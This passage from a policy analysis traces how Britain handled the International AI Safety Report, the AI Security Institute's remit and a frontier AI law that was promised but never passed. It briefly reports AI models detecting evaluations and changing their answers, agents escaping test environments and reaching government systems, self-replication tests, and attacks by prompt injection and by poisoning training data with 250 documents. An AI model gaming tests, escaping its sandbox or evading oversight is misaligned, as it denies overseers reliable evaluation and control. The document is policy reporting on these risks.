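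The institute then did some of this work. In an account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which researchers asked a language model to recommend careers for invented teenagers, varying the teenagers' sex and their parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of cases and a historian in 4%. For one with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers also tested image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes.

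Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, announced that same month in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts. In the press release a year later, Hogarth said the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

Bias may have become a lower priority at the institute before Kyle ruled it out. When staff listed their priorities in October 2024, they still included societal impacts, but their examples were the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether AI gives safe advice, not bias. This does not prove that work on bias had ended, but it makes the February 2025 change look less abrupt.

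*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published after the renaming, names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It does not list bias as one of them. The institute still planned to study career advice from AI, but now to find out whether the advice helped or harmed users' wellbeing.

The agenda is more explicit about loss of control than Kyle's statement to Parliament. It describes 50 tasks for testing whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet, one of the abilities that Bengio's experts had linked to the risk. The first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each, were also partly for research on keeping capable systems under human control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

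The agenda also covers risks that Kyle's February texts leave out. Its societal resilience programme, which the institute called a new activity for 2025, was to track threats to economic stability from labour market changes and to health from unreliable answers. Its human influence programme was to run experiments on how AI persuades and deceives people. Both subjects therefore have their own research programmes, although Rachovitsa thought the agenda left little room for either. The institute's work did change, since it no longer listed bias and had begun to study AI's effect on jobs.

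## What the government did with the report afterwards

Britain kept the International AI Safety Report going after February 2025, and new editions followed. But ministers seldom mentioned it when answering questions about AI risk in Parliament, and the law Kyle had promised for the most powerful AI did not appear.

### New editions

The report moved from GOV.UK, the government's website, to its own site. Bengio also began issuing short updates between the annual editions because, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), AI was changing too quickly for one report a year.

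The first update, in October 2025, dealt with capabilities. Leading AI systems could complete over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year and none at the start of 2024. By the time the update came out, the figure had passed 70%. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Models also increasingly showed signs of detecting when they were being tested, and changed their answers, which is a problem for a government whose main safety measure is testing.

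A second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, on safeguards, followed in November. In it, Bengio and colleagues described some progress against "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get round its safeguards. Skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. Attackers could also make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data. By then, at least 12 companies had published plans for managing the most serious risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

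The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added more specific forecasts and narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, and said their work would complement that of others who cover these concerns, including a new UN scientific panel. They also warned that testing models before release had become harder, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected.

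The 2026 edition is narrower in scope than the 2025 one and closer to the remit Kyle had given the AI Security Institute (AISI) a year earlier, when he excluded bias from its work. Bengio said he had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation" and did not say who had asked for the change.

AISI still ran the secretariat with Bengio's institute, Mila. AISI supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition and Mila five, compared with eight from AISI and two from Mila for the first edition. The Crown still held the copyright. The participating countries do not seem to have agreed on the permanent international home that Britain had said it was waiting for. Bengio treated the UN panel, a possible candidate, as a separate project. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the first advisory panel but is not among the countries listed for the second.

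A junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote the British foreword this time. He repeated Kyle's argument that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. He also counted the Paris summit among earlier successes, a year after Britain refused to sign its declaration. In the PR Newswire announcement, he said the report gave governments the evidence "to take the right decisions today", but he did not name any decision that Britain had based on it.

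### Who cited the report

The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, prepared a paper for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI controllable. The Library explained loss of control using the 2025 report's distinction between passive and active routes, and repeated the report's finding that some systems had begun to show early versions of the abilities needed to undermine oversight.

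Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, had asked for the debate because of a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service. In October 2025 McCallum said his staff needed to think about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. Two months later, AISI reported that some of the capabilities AI would need to escape control were improving.

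The government had meanwhile commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control incident. In July 2025 RAND's researchers recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that developers have plans for containing an incident, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. Loss of control was one of the hardest problems in Bengio's report, though the report may or may not have prompted the study.

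The Library serves Parliament, so its briefing does not show what ministers did with the report. Ministers' written answers give a little more evidence. In July 2025 an MP asked what Kyle was doing to raise awareness of AI's risks. Clark (2025) replied on his behalf in *Artificial Intelligence* and named the National Security Strategy, the Chronic Risk Analysis (a government assessment of long-term threats) and AISI. She did not mention the report, which her department had published six months earlier.

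This omission proves little, because Clark offered her list as examples and either document may draw on the report. The Chronic Risk Analysis, as she summarised it, raises the concern that AI may advance faster than safety measures, which Bengio's experts shared. The institute she named also housed the report's secretariat.

In December 2025 another MP asked about AI systems that might evade human control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) answered that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". He cited AISI's research and its Alignment Project, which was giving up to £15 million for work on making AI systems reliably follow human values. He did not mention the January 2025 report, where many of those experts had explained their reasons.

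The report's omission from Lloyd of Effra's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is harder to explain. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd answered a question in the Lords for DSIT about Britain's role in the international governance of AI safety. She described AISI's agreements with the United States and Singapore and its coordination of an international network for evaluating AI. Running the secretariat of a report backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations would have been an obvious thing to mention, especially six weeks after the second edition.

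Ministers pointed to the institute in all three answers, though that is a small sample. One likely reason is that AISI belongs to the government, which can direct its work and take credit for it. The report belongs partly to other countries, and its authors are free to reach conclusions that ministers find inconvenient.

### The promised law

In February 2024, before even the interim report came out, Kyle promised that Labour, then in opposition, would pass a law compelling AI companies to share the results of their safety tests. Labour's manifesto that June promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation.

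Kyle explained what he meant on 5 November 2024, in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, published as *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The leading companies had already agreed to a voluntary code, and he said he would put it into law so that they had to submit new models to the institute for testing before release. He would also make the institute an arm's-length body, giving it some independence from ministers.

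Lord Strasburger, a member of the committee, raised Geoffrey Hinton's fear that humanity could lose control of AI. He asked whether the institute would "have teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle said the potential dangers had to be taken very seriously and that governments could influence how AI developed. He did not say whether the institute could stop a release.

Four weeks later he played down how much the law would change. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself," he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He said he was "merely" giving it legal force, and he stressed this because companies "might be listening". He also said that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. This is a strong argument for a law, but the law he described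 was modest. Companies would have had to let the institute test their models, but Kyle did not say they would have to act on what it found.

Kyle was also too confident about testing. He told the MPs that the institute's work before deployment "makes sure that all the issues you can imagine are taken care of". Eight weeks later he published the International AI Safety Report, which said that existing tests often miss hazards. The 2026 edition was more pessimistic. A legal right to test models would have been useful, but it could not have guaranteed that they were safe.

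In the same session Kyle complained that technology companies, unlike the makers of the bottles and pens on the committee's table, could release products online without first proving them safe. The safety cases described in the International AI Safety Report rest on a similar principle, but Kyle was talking about social media algorithms and did not propose requiring such proof for frontier AI.

Kyle wanted to make the institute independent so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. Ten weeks later he renamed it and announced that it would not work on bias. Those changes made his case for independence look stronger, because if Parliament had already set the institute's objectives in law, as he proposed, he might have needed its consent to change them.

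The government had promised to consult on the law by spring 2025. In March, Clark said that ministers were still refining their proposals and would consult "in due course". In June, according to the House of Lords Library, the Guardian reported that ministers had given up on a short bill in that session of Parliament and would introduce a more comprehensive one in the next. Kyle, who was still in charge of DSIT, had warned MPs six months earlier against a law that tried "to name every possible use" of AI and led to over-regulation. A comprehensive bill could avoid that, but it would take longer to write and give more people grounds to object.

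Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, moved away from the broad bill. According to the House of Lords Library, she told the Commons science committee in December 2025 that she was thinking of particular problems that might need action, not "a big all-encompassing bill". She still saw a need for legislation on AI safety, and Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said MPs would hold her to it. Ministers had by then moved from a narrow bill to a broad one and then to targeted measures, without publishing a draft of any of them.

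The government reportedly delayed the bill in June 2025 because of its scope. The evidence dilemma, the difficulty of deciding whether to act before the evidence is strong, does not explain the delay, because Labour had already decided in its manifesto that it knew enough to regulate the leading companies, and the report gave it no reason to think the risks were smaller. Worry about driving companies away may have contributed. Kyle had told MPs that he wanted a "soft landing" for innovations so that regulation did not stifle them.

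Kendall later said, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. She worried that technology would get round very specific rules if Parliament wrote them. This is a fair objection to detailed laws about particular AI products, but it applies less to a duty to hand over models for testing, which would remain useful as the models changed. Kendall concluded that Parliament needed to legislate faster.

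### The end of Kyle's time in government

Kyle became business secretary in September 2025, and Kendall replaced him at DSIT. When she told Onwurah's committee on 8 July 2026 what she was proudest of from her ten months in the job, she listed support for British AI companies (including a £500 million fund), a ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in science and technology, but not an AI safety law.

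Twelve days later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dismissed Kyle (Young, 2026, *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion*). The bill on late payments to small businesses was still before Parliament. Kendall left the government the same day (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Burnham then scrapped DSIT and added science to the responsibilities of Jonathan Reynolds, the returning business secretary (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*).

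The department that published the report ceased to exist less than 18 months later, and the Cabinet no longer had a minister whose main job was science and technology. Kyle does not seem to have made any public statement about AI risk since his dismissal.

### Ten gaps in British policy

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed account of what was still missing. The committee found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if its assessment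 of a model differs from the developer's.

The MPs listed ten gaps. Britain had not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable. Nobody had legal powers to obtain models for testing or halt their deployment. Developers did not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards. The other gaps concerned independent checks on companies' safety claims, models that companies use internally before release, models that nobody can recall once public, compensation for harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

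The law Kyle described in 2024 would have filled one of these gaps, the lack of legal access to models, and might have helped with independent checks. It would have left most of the others open, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model, which Lord Strasburger had asked about. The two-year delay still mattered, because even a short law would have given AISI a right to see new models at a time when, according to the committee, AI agents broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems.

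The committee noted that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it would struggle to control how a company in California trained one, or to stop people downloading an open-weight model from China. The MPs therefore wanted an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law. They also argued for regulation on the grounds that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, an argument Kyle had used mainly to promote adoption.

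### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). He said countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

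Burnham could cite more recent evidence than Kyle could in Munich. He said there were signs that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. In January 2025, Bengio's experts had reached a similar conclusion about existing safeguards. Burnham made the problem a subject for international negotiation, which Kyle had not done when he published their report.

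The government's language about the risk had changed too. Two days after Burnham spoke, the Press Association reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried about AI causing human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). A year earlier, he had written only that loss of control warranted close attention.

Britain was still not close to passing an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. Britain does not need agreement from the G20, which includes both China and the United States, to require companies to let AISI test models before releasing them in Britain, as Kyle had promised to do in 2024. There is still a case for seeking agreement first, since most of the companies are abroad.
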